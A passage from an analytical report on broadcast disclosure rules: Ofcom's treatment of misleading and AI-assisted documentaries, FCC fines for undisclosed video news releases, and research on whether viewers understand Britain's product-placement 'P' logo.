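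Under Ofcom's two questions, the program was clearly misleading for most of its length, so the argument would be over harm. Channel 4 could say that the deception was the film's subject, that the film itself corrected the false impression, and that the reporting was accurate whoever seemed to deliver it. A critic could cite the Gaza ruling, in which the missing information was also about the person guiding viewers through the program. The deepfake Queen is a weaker precedent for Channel 4 than it looks, since few people could have believed that the real Queen was dancing on a table. Even so, Ofcom would probably not punish a film for a deception that it was always building toward revealing. It is also hard to say what false belief about jobs anyone took away from this program, whereas a drug smuggler's false identity supports a false story.

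Ofcom does not appear to have published a ruling on the program or a count of complaints about it. Wider figures suggest that few people complain about AI. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reports 234 complaints containing any of a long list of AI-related terms across all platforms between November 2023 and May 2026, or about eight a month. An earlier search for "ChatGPT" found five complaints about broadcasting over three years, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025). Three accused a program of materially misleading viewers, and none of the five concerned *Dispatches*. By comparison, a single discussion of breastfeeding on Channel 5 drew 1,866 complaints in June 2025, according to Ofcom's list of the year's most complained-about programs.

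These figures may mean that British broadcasters rarely use AI to deceive, or that they do it well enough that viewers don't notice and so don't complain. Viewers could tell that ITV had shown the wrong riot from the shape of the police vehicles, but someone generating the scene with AI today could avoid that mistake by specifying the correct vehicles.

Ofcom kept to its approach in 2026. In an AI strategy published in June, Ofcom (2026) describes its regulation as broadly neutral about technology and focused on outcomes, so companies can use AI without asking permission if they are confident they will use it responsibly. Ofcom had interviewed studios and AI production companies, and it warned about misuse, reduced trust in news, and the difficulty of checking synthetic material during live programs. It might eventually help the industry establish standards, but none for broadcasters have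 followed so far. Ofcom has separately examined labels and watermarks for online content. Its list of notes to broadcasters up to May 26, 2026 contains nothing on synthetic media after the 2023 note.

Ofcom may start using AI to check broadcasters as well. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* (2026) describes a plan to test whether language models can help the regulator analyze news at scale, which could make it less dependent on complaints. But a model that reads transcripts would probably help more with questions of balance than with faked footage, because a transcript might show one-sided coverage but not that a clip was filmed in the wrong year.

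### Warnings before broadcast

In the three best-documented cases, the broadcaster accepted somebody else's word. Central's managers were far from the filming, and the makers of *The Connection* knew things that Central did not. BBC staff asked questions but broadcast the film without getting full replies, and HOYO's staff knew things that the BBC did not. ITV's compliance officer accepted a wrong answer after asking the right question. Nobody at ITV seems to have known the truth, though anyone with a copy of the 1989 program could have discovered it.

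Heavier fines would not obviously have helped at ITV or the BBC. A fine can deter someone who is considering whether to cheat, but ITV's director was not considering that. Fines can also persuade managers to spend more on checking. ITV responded by requiring current affairs producers to complete a form listing the source of their archive footage, and the BBC promised better procedures for commissioning and compliance. Carlton had also promised new procedures and new staff in 1998. Such promises are easy to make, and Ofcom has no equivalent here of the outside verifiers for phone-in competitions.

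The evidence on repeat offenses is thin. ITV paid its large fines for rigged phone-ins three years before the video-game clip, but the phone-in staff had cheated on purpose and the documentary makers had not, so the second offense was hardly a repeat of the first. The BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned in November 2025 over a misleading edit of footage of President Trump in the current affairs program *Panorama*, the trade publication IBC reports. The BBC had broadcast that edit in October 2024, before the Gaza film, so it does not show that the BBC ignored Ofcom's ruling. But it does suggest that the failures in the Gaza case were not confined to one outside production company.

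No one seems to have counted how many doubtful scenes compliance staff removed before broadcast. Because these removals leave no public record, while every failure produces a ruling, the British rules could be working much better than these cases suggest, and outsiders probably couldn't tell.

### Outcome test or mandatory label

Ofcom's approach has an advantage over a rule that requires a label on all AI-generated material. Suppose a documentary uses AI to remove a microphone from the corner of a shot, to clean up the sound of an old speech, and to show a minister accepting a bribe that nobody offered. The labeling rule would treat all three the same way. Viewers who saw the label on the microphone shot and the speech might learn to ignore it before the bribe scene. Ofcom would be concerned only about the bribe scene, and it would be just as concerned if the producers had staged it with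 an actor.

An outcome test also prevents broadcasters from using a caption as an excuse. If the makers of *The Connection* had put "some scenes reconstructed" on screen for three seconds, they could have argued that they complied with section 3.7. Under Rule 2.2, Ofcom could still ask whether viewers came away believing the heroin route was real. The test also does not go out of date, since Ofcom wrote it before anyone had heard of deepfakes and has not needed to change it for them.

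The main objection is that the test works too late. Ofcom cannot correct what viewers believe during the program, and its decisions have taken from four months for ITV's clip to eight for the Gaza film. The ITC took more than two years over *The Connection*, although *The Guardian* had to discover the fraud first. A caption reaches people while they are watching, and requiring one makes it clear what a compliance officer should look for. A producer can answer "Did you generate any of this with AI?" in a minute, whereas "Will this materially mislead anyone?" can lead to a long discussion that a busy team may prefer to skip.

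This objection is partly unfair, because regulators enforce labeling rules after the broadcast too. Section 3.7 required a label, and the makers of *The Connection* ignored it. A caption requirement will not stop a producer who is willing to pass off candy as heroin. The label rule does have a real advantage with producers who are honest but careless, or who persuade themselves that a generated shot is close enough to the truth. There are probably far more of these than outright fakers.

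A label rule has a further advantage if detection is getting harder. Like Volvo's stunt, *The Connection* involved several people who could have talked. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, said the AI presenter showed how easy it is to deceive audiences with content "they have no way of verifying." A test that relies on someone noticing harm is weakest when audiences can't verify what they see. A label rule has the same weakness when a producer lies, but the lie is at least easy to prove once an insider comes forward, because nobody has to argue about whether the audience was materially misled.

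The two approaches can coexist, as sections 3.1 and 3.7 did in the ITC's code. A less burdensome arrangement would be to make producers disclose to the broadcaster and let the broadcaster decide what viewers need to know. ITV's archive form already works this way. If extended to AI, the form would list every generated or altered shot before delivery, including the one with the microphone removed, and an editor could decide to caption only the minister or, better, to cut the scene. The form would not have revealed the narrator's father, because no one had thought to include that question. The arrangement would also depend on the editor refusing to broadcast a program until every box was filled in, the step the BBC missed.

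## Company-made news items on American television

Since 1960, American law has required anyone who takes a payment to put material into a program to tell the station, which must then tell the audience. Congress set up this chain of reporting after the payola scandal, in which record companies had secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs. The rules proved harder to apply when companies began making their own news items and giving them to newsrooms for free.

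### Payola

Congress first required radio stations to name their sponsors in 1927, before the payola scandal, and kept the requirement in section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 317). The requirement covered payments to the station, but payola went to the disc jockey, often without the station's knowledge, so the station had no payment to announce.

Congress closed this gap in September 1960, in the same act that outlawed rigged quizzes. The provision, now section 507, requires both the person who pays and the person who accepts to report the payment to the station. The station must then make an announcement as if it had taken the money itself.

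The sponsorship announcement can be brief. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Broadcast and Cable Television* (2013) that a station must make it at least once during the sponsored material, in writing or speech, unless the sponsor is obvious.

### News made by publicists

A video news release is a news-style video that a company or agency commissions and supplies to stations for their newscasts. It typically includes interviews and a publicist's narration, so a station can run it whole or have its own reporter read the script. A release with national distribution cost at least $20,000, according to PR News, a trade publication. It filled two minutes of a station's newscast at little or no cost to the station.

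In April 2005, during a controversy over the Bush administration's use of these videos, the FCC warned stations that they generally had to disclose where such material came from (*Commission Reminds Broadcast Licensees, Cable Operators and Others of Requirements*, 2005).

The Center for Media and Democracy, a nonprofit group critical of the public relations industry, then checked whether stations disclosed the source of such items. For its first report, *Fake TV News* (2006), it followed 36 video news releases over ten months. It found that 77 stations had aired the releases, or related satellite interviews, 98 times without telling viewers the source. That August, the FCC sent letters of inquiry to the owners of all 77 stations.

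Farsetta and Price (2006), in *Still Not the News*, repeated the exercise for the Center with 109 releases from three public relations firms. They had clipping services search newscasts for speakers' names and unusual phrases from each release, then compared the results with the original videos. Between April and October 2006, 46 stations aired 33 of the releases a total of 54 times. Forty-eight of those broadcasts had no disclosure, and only two had a clear one. The Center was campaigning for disclosure, so it may have been strict about what counted as clear. But it posted video of 45 of the 54 newscasts online, and judging whether a broadcast had any disclosure at all takes little interpretation.

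One of the three firms, D S Simon Productions, had started including the sponsor's name in its releases, apparently in response to the first report. The name appeared on screen at the end, and the publicist signed off "on behalf of" the client. Farsetta and Price found 15 newscasts that used footage from these releases, and 12 of them gave viewers no disclosure. WMGM, a station in southern New Jersey, made only one cut to a release for the cold remedy Zicam, removing the on-screen notice. Its reporter reread the script almost word for word but left out the spoken notice.

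In the British documentaries, someone had usually hidden from the broadcaster who was behind the material, but at WMGM the maker had included that information in the file and the station removed it.

### When free footage counts as payment

When the FCC questioned stations, they tended to reply that nobody had paid them. Whether that is a good answer depends on an exemption that Congress added to section 317 in 1960, which takes three steps to apply.

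1. **Something of value.** The station must have received money, a service or some other "valuable consideration". Film can qualify. In 1958 the FCC decided that a manufacturers' association had given a station valuable consideration by supplying films of a Senate hearing about a strike.
2. **The exemption.** Property that a supplier provides free, or for a nominal charge, for use on a broadcast normally does not count. Otherwise a station would have to announce every borrowed sofa.
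3. **The exception to the exemption.** Free property does count if the supplier provides it in exchange for showing or naming a person, product or brand more than its use on the program reasonably requires.

The third step is difficult because the two sides may never have discussed an exchange. Congress therefore gave examples. In one, a bus company makes a scenic travel film and sends it to stations for free. The station need not announce anything if the film neither shows nor mentions the company's buses, or if a recognizable bus only passes briefly along a highway. But if the film shows the bus "to an extent disproportionate to the subject matter", the station must name the company, because by using the film it has in effect agreed to advertise the buses.

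The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2011), which proposed a fine for WMGM, applies this example to Zicam. The item, which the agency took to be about treating a cold, included four shots of Zicam and a doctor who recommended it by name. He also suggested a decongestant, rest and chicken soup, but mentioned no other brand. The FCC concluded that the item featured Zicam too much, as in the example of the bus that appears too often.

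WMGM had named a sponsor, Shore Memorial Hospital, which paid for the weekly health segment but had nothing to do with the video. The FCC thought the announcement might have made the confusion worse. A viewer who had just heard the hospital's name had some reason to think the medical advice came from the hospital.

The other item that drew a fine in 2011 was about the popularity of convertibles in summer and aired on KMSP, a Fox station in Minneapolis. It showed three General Motors (GM) cars in about 12 shots and no other company's cars, according to TV Technology's *Fox Station Fined $4,000 for Omission of Sponsorship ID*.

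The FCC had set out its reasoning four years earlier, in a case against the cable company Comcast. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007) concerned four items on CN8, Comcast's regional channel, and treated each free video as the valuable consideration. TV Technology's *FCC tightens rules on fake news* reported that this was the first such finding. The principle was new for video news releases but went back at least to the strike films of 1958.

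Whether a brand's exposure is disproportionate depends on what the item is supposed to be about. O'Dwyer's, a public relations trade publication, printed the script of the convertible item (under the wrong station's name). Much of the script is about whether GM could recover from years of poor sales and a poor reputation. Twelve shots of GM cars are quite natural in a story about GM, though they would be lopsided in one about convertibles.

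One of the CN8 items, about the 75th anniversary of the baking mix Bisquick, is an even odder fit, because it is hard to see how a story about Bisquick could show too much of it. The FCC still found a violation, because the manufacturer had supplied promotional material with more than "fleeting or transient" references to the brand. By that reasoning, the test is whether the item works as an advertisement. That is probably a better test, but a station's lawyer would not have inferred it from the bus example.

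The brand test also misses persuasion that doesn't involve a product. In May 2006, WTOK in Mississippi aired a release ridiculing the idea that global warming was making hurricanes worse. Farsetta and Price traced it to TCS Daily, a website published by a lobbying firm whose clients included ExxonMobil. Stricter disclosure duties apply to material on controversial issues, so WTOK may have had to name the supplier even though no brand appeared. But "Video provided by TCS Daily" would have meant nothing to most viewers. A company that wants to hide its role can put another organization's name on the label, so a sponsor label may not tell viewers who is behind the material.

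### The editorial judgment argument

Broadcasters' trade groups agreed that stations should disclose when a company had made a news item, and the dispute was over whether the government should require it (Pew Research Center, 2006).

Fox objected to the entire KMSP inquiry as an intrusion on its editorial discretion, according to Next TV's *FCC Fines Fox $4,000 Over 2006 Video News Release*. The company compared the GM video to a press release, which a station may quote without an announcement. It also argued that the threat of penalties would lead stations to censor themselves and avoid legitimate stories.

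According to Wiley Rein's *FCC Issues Fines for Airing Video News Releases Without Sponsorship Identification* (2011), a law firm's alert, the FCC replied that it has broad power to investigate possible violations, that its decision left stations free to gather and edit news as they wished, and that the rule requires disclosure without directly restricting what anyone can say.

The FCC later confirmed the fine. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, explains that the agency lets stations air press releases without an announcement only where references to a brand are fleeting. KMSP had also argued that it paid its parent network for the video. The FCC accepted that a station that pays for footage usually has its own reasons for airing it, but dismissed these payments as little more than bookkeeping within one company. Comcast had earlier faced fines even though it paid an outside service,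 CNN Newsource, for access to its videos.

The lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought KMSP could have complied by showing an on-screen credit reading "Video provided by General Motors". Those five words are a small burden, and a newsroom that would drop a story to avoid them probably didn't value the story much. Farsetta made a similar point to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006), saying the broadcasters might have had an argument "if anyone was talking about banning" the releases.

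Fox's objection is stronger against the brand test than against the caption. To apply the test, an official has to decide what a news story was about and how much attention a company deserved in it, and those are editorial judgments. A producer who wants to obey the rule has to guess what the official will decide.

The news directors' own association had a simpler standard in its code, which was that newsrooms should label all material from companies and other non-editorial sources. Under a law like that, the FCC would only need to determine where the footage came from. Stations would have to caption harmless material too, such as a hospital's pictures of an operating room, and viewers might pay less attention to captions they saw every night. But even with more labels, the rule would intrude less on editorial judgment than the one broadcasters were fighting.

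### What a violation cost

Next TV's *FCC Hits CN8 Over Video News Releases* reported in 2007 that Comcast's channel CN8 faced five fines of $4,000, or $20,000 in all. Comcast argued that section 317 did not cover cable, but the FCC had extended the rule to cable operators' own programs in 1975. Comcast paid at least $16,000, for the four later items. The FCC took no further action until March 24, 2011, when it proposed fining the stations KMSP and WMGM $4,000 each. The KMSP item had aired four years and nine months earlier.

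By then, the FCC had proposed seven fines totaling $28,000. The average per station depends on how many stations the complaints covered, and reports differ. MPR News' *FCC hits KMSP with $4K fine over video news release* (2011) counts KMSP and 137 other stations. That figure may count broadcasts rather than stations, because Fox News had earlier quoted the Center for Media and Democracy as referring to nearly 140 other undisclosed releases. The Center's own list of 111 stations that aired releases or satellite interviews without disclosure is probably safer to use.

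Even that list leaves out every broadcast the Center never looked for. Its second study covered only about 2% of the roughly 5,000 releases that firms offered to newsrooms in those six months. If the other releases did as well as the 109 it tracked, stations aired about

48 × 5,000 / 109 ≈ 2,200

of them without disclosure. This is a rough estimate. The Center chose fully narrated releases from three major firms, which may have been unusually popular, but its searches also missed some broadcasts. All seven fines were for broadcasts from this period, so it is fair to spread them over the total.

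| $28,000 spread over | Number | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stations on the Center's list | 111 | $252 |
| Undisclosed broadcasts in its two studies | 146 | $192 |
| Estimated undisclosed broadcasts, April to October 2006 | 2,200 | $13 |

All seven fines together would not have paid for two video news releases at $20,000 each. That price overstates what a station saved by airing a release, since the client paid for it and a local crew could have filmed an item about colds for much less. But a station that cared only about fines needed to save only $13 to make it worth the risk of not disclosing the source.

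Larger fines would not have helped much on their own. Even at the 2006 maximum of $32,500 per violation, seven fines would have averaged about $100 per undisclosed broadcast, still less than the cost of a crew for a day. The bigger problem was that the FCC punished only about one in 300 of these broadcasts. It depended on a small nonprofit to find them and left most of the group's complaints unresolved.

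The FCC's fine was also the same whether an editor had deliberately cut out the sponsor's name or had never seen it. In a footnote to its case against Comcast, the FCC noted that somebody had apparently edited the words "Video provided by Trend Micro" out of a CN8 report on laptop security, but it proposed the standard $4,000 for that item, as it did for the others. WMGM's fine was the standard amount too.

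None of the seven fines arose from the Center's first report, although the FCC had written to every station in it. The agency generally has five years from a broadcast to sue for an unpaid fine, and by March 2011 that period had run out for nearly every broadcast in the report, unless the stations had agreed to extend it. CommLawCenter's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* suggested that the FCC would soon act on many of the remaining complaints, but few fines seem to have followed.

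### When the sponsor pays cash

The FCC has penalized stations more heavily for airing paid material. In 2014 it fined a radio licensee $44,000, eleven times the standard amount, for inadequately identifying news-like spots from Workers Independent News.

The largest case involved Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the biggest owners of American television stations. In December 2017, the FCC proposed fining it about $13.4 million. Sinclair had a paid agreement with a Utah cancer foundation, and the agency alleged that stations had aired the resulting material more than 1,700 times without proper disclosure. Some of it looked like ordinary stories in local newscasts.

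The proposed fine came to a little under $7,900 per broadcast, about twice what KMSP faced. The total was nearly 500 times as large as the seven earlier fines combined, mostly because the FCC counted far more broadcasts. The agency also had a contract, so it did not need to infer a deal from how often a product appeared on screen.

In May 2020, Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million to settle the labeling case, along with investigations into what it had told the FCC about its failed attempt to buy another broadcaster, Tribune Media, and into whether it had negotiated in good faith with companies that carry its stations. Because the settlement covered these other matters, the $13.4 million is a better measure of the penalty for a missing label, although it was only a proposal.

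### Whether newsrooms changed

The Center's two studies allow a rough comparison of newsrooms before and after the first burst of publicity. Stations disclosed nothing in the 98 broadcasts in the first study, and made at least some attempt in six of the 54 in the second, or 11%. Ten stations appeared in both studies, and only two of them disclosed the source the second time. The comparison is rough because the first study included satellite interviews and the second did not. Both studies ended before the FCC had fined anyone for a video news release, so they can't show what the fines achieved.

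Stations changed how they edited the releases more than how they labeled them. The share of broadcasts with edited footage rose from 64% to 85%, and the share in which local staff replaced the publicist's narration rose from 61% to 85%. Stations added other footage in 22% of cases, up from 13%. Newsrooms may have been doing more of their own work, but local narration also makes it hard to tell that a publicist wrote the script, as it did at WMGM.

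The news directors' association complained that the investigation was having a chilling effect on newsrooms. If so, the rule may have led some stations to stop using releases before anyone had paid a fine, as its supporters would hope. But the association was asking the FCC to drop the inquiry, so it had a reason to exaggerate, and WMGM still aired its Zicam item two months after the FCC's letters went out.

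Nobody seems to have repeated the Center's monitoring after the fines of 2011, so it is unclear whether stations later used fewer releases or labeled more of them. By then, concern was shifting to companies that paid for a place in the news. In June 2011, researchers for the FCC, responding partly to press reports about the practice, suggested making stations keep an online record of such payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC report suggests more disclosure of 'pay-to-play' news* (2011). Sponsors may have switched from supplying free footage to paying stations, or journalists may just have begun to notice the payments. A public record would have helped show which explanation was right and let outsiders look for violations without matching phrases from thousands of newscasts.

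### What viewers make of the source

Viewers can't easily identify these items. Researchers showed 157 people realistic local news stories, some of them made from video news releases, and asked who had supplied the footage. The answers suggested that the releases deceive people. The researchers recruited participants through chains of acquaintances, so the group did not represent the general audience, but there is no obvious reason other viewers would have done much better.

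Some observers of the news business have predicted that news stories, and the industry as a whole, would lose credibility if people knew how often outsiders supplied the content. Tewksbury, Jensen and Coe (2011), in *Video News Releases and the Public*, designed an experiment around that prediction, using on-screen labels that identified outside suppliers. A loss of credibility would not necessarily count against labels, since a viewer who learns that Zicam's maker supplied a report on colds probably ought to trust the report less. But it would give newsrooms a commercial reason to remove the labels. If labels did not reduce a story's credibility at all, newsrooms would have less to fear from them, but how they helped viewers would be less clear.

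Publicity about hidden releases may have a broader effect than a label on one item. In another experiment, people with more persuasion knowledge about video news releases were more likely to see news as commercialized and to support disclosure. The researchers warned that this knowledge could also hurt honest reports, because viewers might suspect releases where there were none. This is nearly the opposite of the implied truth effect, in which unlabeled items gain credibility. The difference may depend on whether viewers expect labels. Viewers who trust stations to label company footage can reasonably be less wary of unlabeled reports, while those who have heard that stations remove the labels can't tell which reports to doubt and may end up doubting all of them.

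## The British product placement logo

Product placement means paying a television channel or program maker to include a product in a program. On February 28, 2011, Britain first allowed it in programs made for British audiences and required channels to mark those that contained it with a bold letter P. American stations can choose their own words to name a sponsor, but British channels have all used this symbol from the start. Researchers have therefore been able to ask viewers over several years whether they know what it means.

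### The 2011 rule

The logo must appear for three seconds at the start and end of a program and after every advertising break, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom's 'P' for product placement* (2011). Channels ran an on-screen campaign to explain the logo. European law required countries to identify product placement at these points but let them choose how. Britain, France and Belgium used logos, while Poland and the Netherlands used text such as "This program contains product placement."

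A viewer who understands the P logo learns that somebody paid to include a product, but not which product or who paid. Ofcom's *Product placement on TV*, a leaflet for viewers, explains that props do not count as placement if the program makers bought them or got them free, and neither does a logo on the clothes of somebody interviewed in the street. So a kitchen scene in a soap opera might show a dozen brands when a company paid to include only one of them.

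The rule also exempts programs first broadcast outside the United Kingdom, such as American drama series. If an American series and a British one both show a detective drinking a soda whose maker paid for the scene, only the British series needs the logo. Viewers who rely on the logo could reasonably conclude that the American series contains no product placement, which is another example of the implied truth effect.

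The exemption is practical because, as Sky pointed out in one case, a British broadcaster will often not know what deals a foreign producer has made. Ofcom's *Live Rugby Championship, Sky Sports Main Event, 17 August 2024, 08:05* (2025) describes the case, which concerned references to a betting company, TAB, in match coverage that Sky had acquired from abroad. The law firm Wiggin reports that the placement rules were no longer at issue because the program came from abroad and Sky had received no payment for the references.

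The logo is one of several rules on product placement. Channels may not accept placement in news or children's programs, or in religious, current affairs and consumer advice programs made for British audiences. Tobacco companies may not place products in any program, and makers of alcohol, gambling products and unhealthy food may not place theirs in British programs. Where placement is legal, the product must suit the program's subject, and the program may not promote it or give it undue prominence.

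### What viewers thought the P meant

In June 2011, less than four months after the logo appeared, the polling company Populus showed it to more than 2,000 adults and asked what it stood for. Only 9% knew, and 75% had no idea, according to Advanced Television's *90% don't recognise Product Placement symbol* (2011). Another 11% thought it had to do with parking, which is what a large P usually means on a British street. A further 2% took it for some kind of pay point, and 1% connected it with PayPal.

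Ofcom later added the logo to its regular survey of television viewers. Each year, interviewers visited about 2,000 adults with television sets, showed them the logo, and asked whether they had ever noticed it at the beginning or end of a program or after an advertising break. They asked those who said yes what it was for. Ofcom's *UK audience attitudes towards broadcast media* (2017) reports that 14% had noticed the logo and could explain it in 2014, 15% in 2015 and 14% in 2016. In 2016, another 21% had noticed it but could not explain it, and 64% had never noticed it.

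Younger viewers did only slightly better. Among people aged 16 to 34, 17% could explain the logo, compared with 6% of those over 65. The younger group was much more likely to have noticed it (44% against 19%), but most of those who had did not know what it meant.

The latest figures are from TRP Research in 2018. Bowie's blog post *TV Logos Viewers Don't Understand* quotes them without giving the sample or the wording of the questions. TRP found that 30% of viewers recalled seeing the symbol and 22% knew what it meant. The 22% is probably a share of all viewers. If it is a share of the 30%, only about 7% of viewers both recalled the symbol and understood it.

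The surveys asked different questions, so 9%, 14% and 22% are not reliable evidence of slow progress. Populus gave no hint in the question Advanced Television reports. Ofcom's interviewers mentioned television programs and advertising breaks, which made answers such as "parking" unlikely, but they asked only people who had noticed the logo what it meant, leaving out others who might have guessed. Only Ofcom's own figures are properly comparable, and they did not change in three years. Even on the most favorable reading of TRP's result, 78% of viewers did not know what the symbol meant after it had been on television for seven years.

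Part of the trouble may be that many viewers had not heard of product placement, and an icon cannot teach them what it is. In 2016, when Ofcom's interviewers described various commercial messages, only 34% of adults said they were aware of product placement on television, compared with 59% for sponsorship announcements. Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes research on viewers' attitudes towards commercial references in TV programmes* summarizes later Ofcom research, in which participants generally accepted commercial references as part of television. They still wanted to be able to tell advertising from programs, so the poor recognition of the P does not mean that viewers don't care.

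### Icons and words in the laboratory

Surveys can show that few people understand the logo, but not whether a different label would work better. In *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure*, Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2015) compared the labels used in Europe. They tracked the eye movements of 180 students at a Dutch university as they watched seven and a half minutes of a Dutch police series. The coffee brand Nescafé was visible on a machine for 11 seconds and on a cup for 14.

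The researchers randomly gave each student one of four versions, with either no label, a "PP" logo, the sentence "This program contains product placement", or both the logo and the sentence. Every label appeared in the top right corner for six seconds, just after the opening titles. Afterwards the students rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the episode contained advertising, said whether they remembered any brands, and rated Nescafé. The researchers excluded two students because of technical problems, leaving 178, of whom 149 had seen a label.

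| Label | Looked at it | Average time looking | Agreed it contained advertising (1–7) | Remembered Nescafé | Opinion of Nescafé (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.17 | 38% | 4.74 |
| Logo | 8% | 0.04 seconds | 4.20 | 40% | 4.27 |
| Text | 88% | 0.90 seconds | 5.48 | 60% | 4.57 |
| Text and logo | 94% | 1.19 seconds | 5.04 | 43% | 4.69 |

Only four of the 50 students who had the logo on their screens looked at it, and the 50 as a group were no better at recognizing the advertising than students who had no label.

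Boerman and colleagues concluded that text and logo together worked best, although the text alone scored higher on recognizing advertising and remembering the brand. Their conclusion comes from a statistical model of a chain of effects. A label attracts the eye, people who have looked at the label look longer at the brand, and people who look longer at the brand are more likely to realize that it is advertising. For the text compared with the logo, the steps multiply out as

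0.83 × 0.40 × 0.79 ≈ 0.26.

Viewers looked at the text for 0.83 seconds longer than at the logo. Each extra second was associated with 0.40 more seconds of looking at the brand, and each second of looking at the brand was associated with a score 0.79 points higher on the seven-point scale. Multiplying these figures gives the text an advantage of about 0.26 points over the logo. The same calculation gives the text and logo together an advantage of 0.37 points over the logo alone and 0.11 over the text alone.

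The chain is plausible, but its middle step, from looking at the label to looking at the brand, was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also did not control how long anyone looked at the coffee machine, and some students may have looked longer because they already suspected advertising. In the simple averages for recognition, only the difference between the text and the logo clearly exceeded chance. The safest conclusion is that the text worked better than the logo. It is unclear whether adding the logo to the text helps.

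The results on brand attitude are weaker still. Through the same chain, the text lowered the students' opinion of Nescafé by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale compared with the logo, and the text and logo together lowered it by 0.04. The simple averages show the opposite, with students who had the logo liking Nescafé least. Almost none of them looked at the logo, so this result may well be chance.

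The experiment put icons at some disadvantage. The logo was smaller than the sentence, which may explain some of the result. The students had also probably seen few such logos, because Dutch television used text. Boerman and van Reijmersdal report that people remember a disclosure better when it is familiar. British viewers had years to get used to the P, but by 2016 nearly two-thirds of British adults said they had never noticed it.

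An icon is also of little use to people who notice it but do not know what it means. In an experiment by Tessitore and Geuens, described in a review by Boerman and van Reijmersdal, only 21% of participants understood a "PP" logo, a figure close to TRP's for the British symbol. When the researchers explained the logo, more people understood it, and those who remembered the brand became less willing to buy it. An icon can therefore work if somebody teaches people what it means. The British campaign tried to teach the whole country, but evidently it reached few people, or reached them once and was forgotten. The EU's icon for AI-generated content will have the same problem unless words accompany it.

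### How long a label must stay on screen

The British logo stays on screen for three seconds. *Sponsorship disclosure* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, 2012) compared a three-second disclosure with a six-second one and with none, among 116 people. The six-second disclosure was better at making viewers recognize the advertising and then view it critically, which slightly lowered their opinion of the brand. Both disclosures made viewers more likely to remember the brand.

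In that experiment, a three-second label helped the advertiser by making the brand more memorable, but did less to make viewers wary. The labels named the brand, and a label that does this partly advertises it. The P probably avoids this problem because it doesn't name the brand, but viewers then have to work out for themselves which product it refers to.

In their review, Boerman and van Reijmersdal also recommend a minimum of three seconds, and they add that a logo should come with text that explains it. The British rule requires the three seconds but not the text. A single letter takes much less time to read than a sentence, but a viewer who is watching the opening scene has to find the label before reading it, and a small letter in a corner is easy to miss in three seconds.

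### What 57 data sets show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest summary of such experiments. It combines 61 papers, based on 57 separate data sets, on disclosures in television, films, magazines, blogs and games. It reports each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when a disclosure makes no difference.

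If half of the viewers see a label and half of all viewers show a given response, a correlation of 0.26 between the two means that about 63% of those who saw the label show the response, compared with 37% of those who didn't. A correlation of −0.11 means that roughly 45% of those who saw the label show it, compared with 55% of those who didn't.

| Response | Correlation with disclosure | Data sets |
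|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 19 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | 17 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism or feeling deceived | 0.110 | 10 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.132 | 26 |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.108 | 33 |
| Recalling the brand | 0.104 (could be chance) | 12 |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.023 (could be chance) | 19 |

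Disclosures are thus moderately effective at helping people recognize advertising, but they have less effect on what people think of the brand and almost none on what people say they will do. A regulator can be fairly satisfied with them as a way to inform viewers, but much less so as a way to help viewers resist the advertising.

The effects varied between studies, partly with the design of the label. The correlation between labeling and recognizing advertising was 0.418 when the label contained the word "advertising" and 0.204 when it did not. The correlation with understanding the intent to persuade was 0.449 when the label mentioned that intent and 0.203 when it did not, though only six results came from labels that mentioned it. Labels that named the brand were associated with better brand recall. The P contains neither the word nor the intent nor the name, so these results suggest it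 would have relatively little effect. However, the comparisons are between different studies, and those with franker labels may have differed in other ways. Experimenters have since varied the wording of AI labels in the same way.

Age mattered more than almost any other factor. The correlation between labels and recognizing advertising was 0.300 among adults but 0.019 among children and adolescents, so on this evidence labels barely helped young people. Britain's ban on product placement in children's programs therefore looks wise, though it does not help a child who watches a soap opera with the family.

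Evidence on timing is mixed. Eisend and colleagues found that labels shown after the content lowered opinions of the brand much more (−0.348) than labels shown earlier. But one of the experiments in Boerman and van Reijmersdal's review had found the opposite, perhaps because people who learn of the placement beforehand can watch it critically. The British rule covers both possibilities by requiring the logo at the start and the end. Eisend and colleagues found no effect of duration, but few of the studies had measured it.

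The damage to brands also shrank over the years of data collection. Viewers may have become used to disclosures or to sponsored content. A later experiment is consistent with this. For *Long-term effects of brand placement disclosure*, Boerman, Tessitore and Müller (2021) recruited 208 people online, 92% of them British, and showed them five minutes of the American comedy *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend* in which two characters argue about a snack called a LUNA Bar. Half of the versions began with six seconds of text stating that the program contained advertising for LUNA Bars.

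People who had the text agreed more strongly that the clip contained advertising, by 5.77 to 3.96 on a seven-point scale. Among people questioned for the first time two to three weeks later, both figures had fallen, to 4.35 and 2.72, but the gap was nearly as wide. The text had no detectable effect on skepticism, opinions of the brand or willingness to buy it, either at once or later. It seems that British viewers can understand a disclosure perfectly well, and remember its message for weeks, when it is a sentence. (On British television this American program would not have needed even the P.)

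### Why the effects shrink at home

An experiment measures what a label can do when people are watching closely. The Dutch students sat about two feet from a screen, in a study they knew was about watching television, and answered questions within minutes. Boerman, Tessitore and Müller removed 53 people who failed attention checks. This is normal practice and gives cleaner data, but inattentive viewers are a large part of a real audience. At home, the logo appears during the opening titles and just after advertising breaks, when people may be making tea or looking at their phones.

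The questions may also inflate the effects. Asking people whether a program contained advertising just after they have seen a label gives them a strong hint about the answer, and viewers at home aren't asked. In a broadcast, a placement can also come half an hour after the last logo, while in a laboratory clip the two are at most a few minutes apart.

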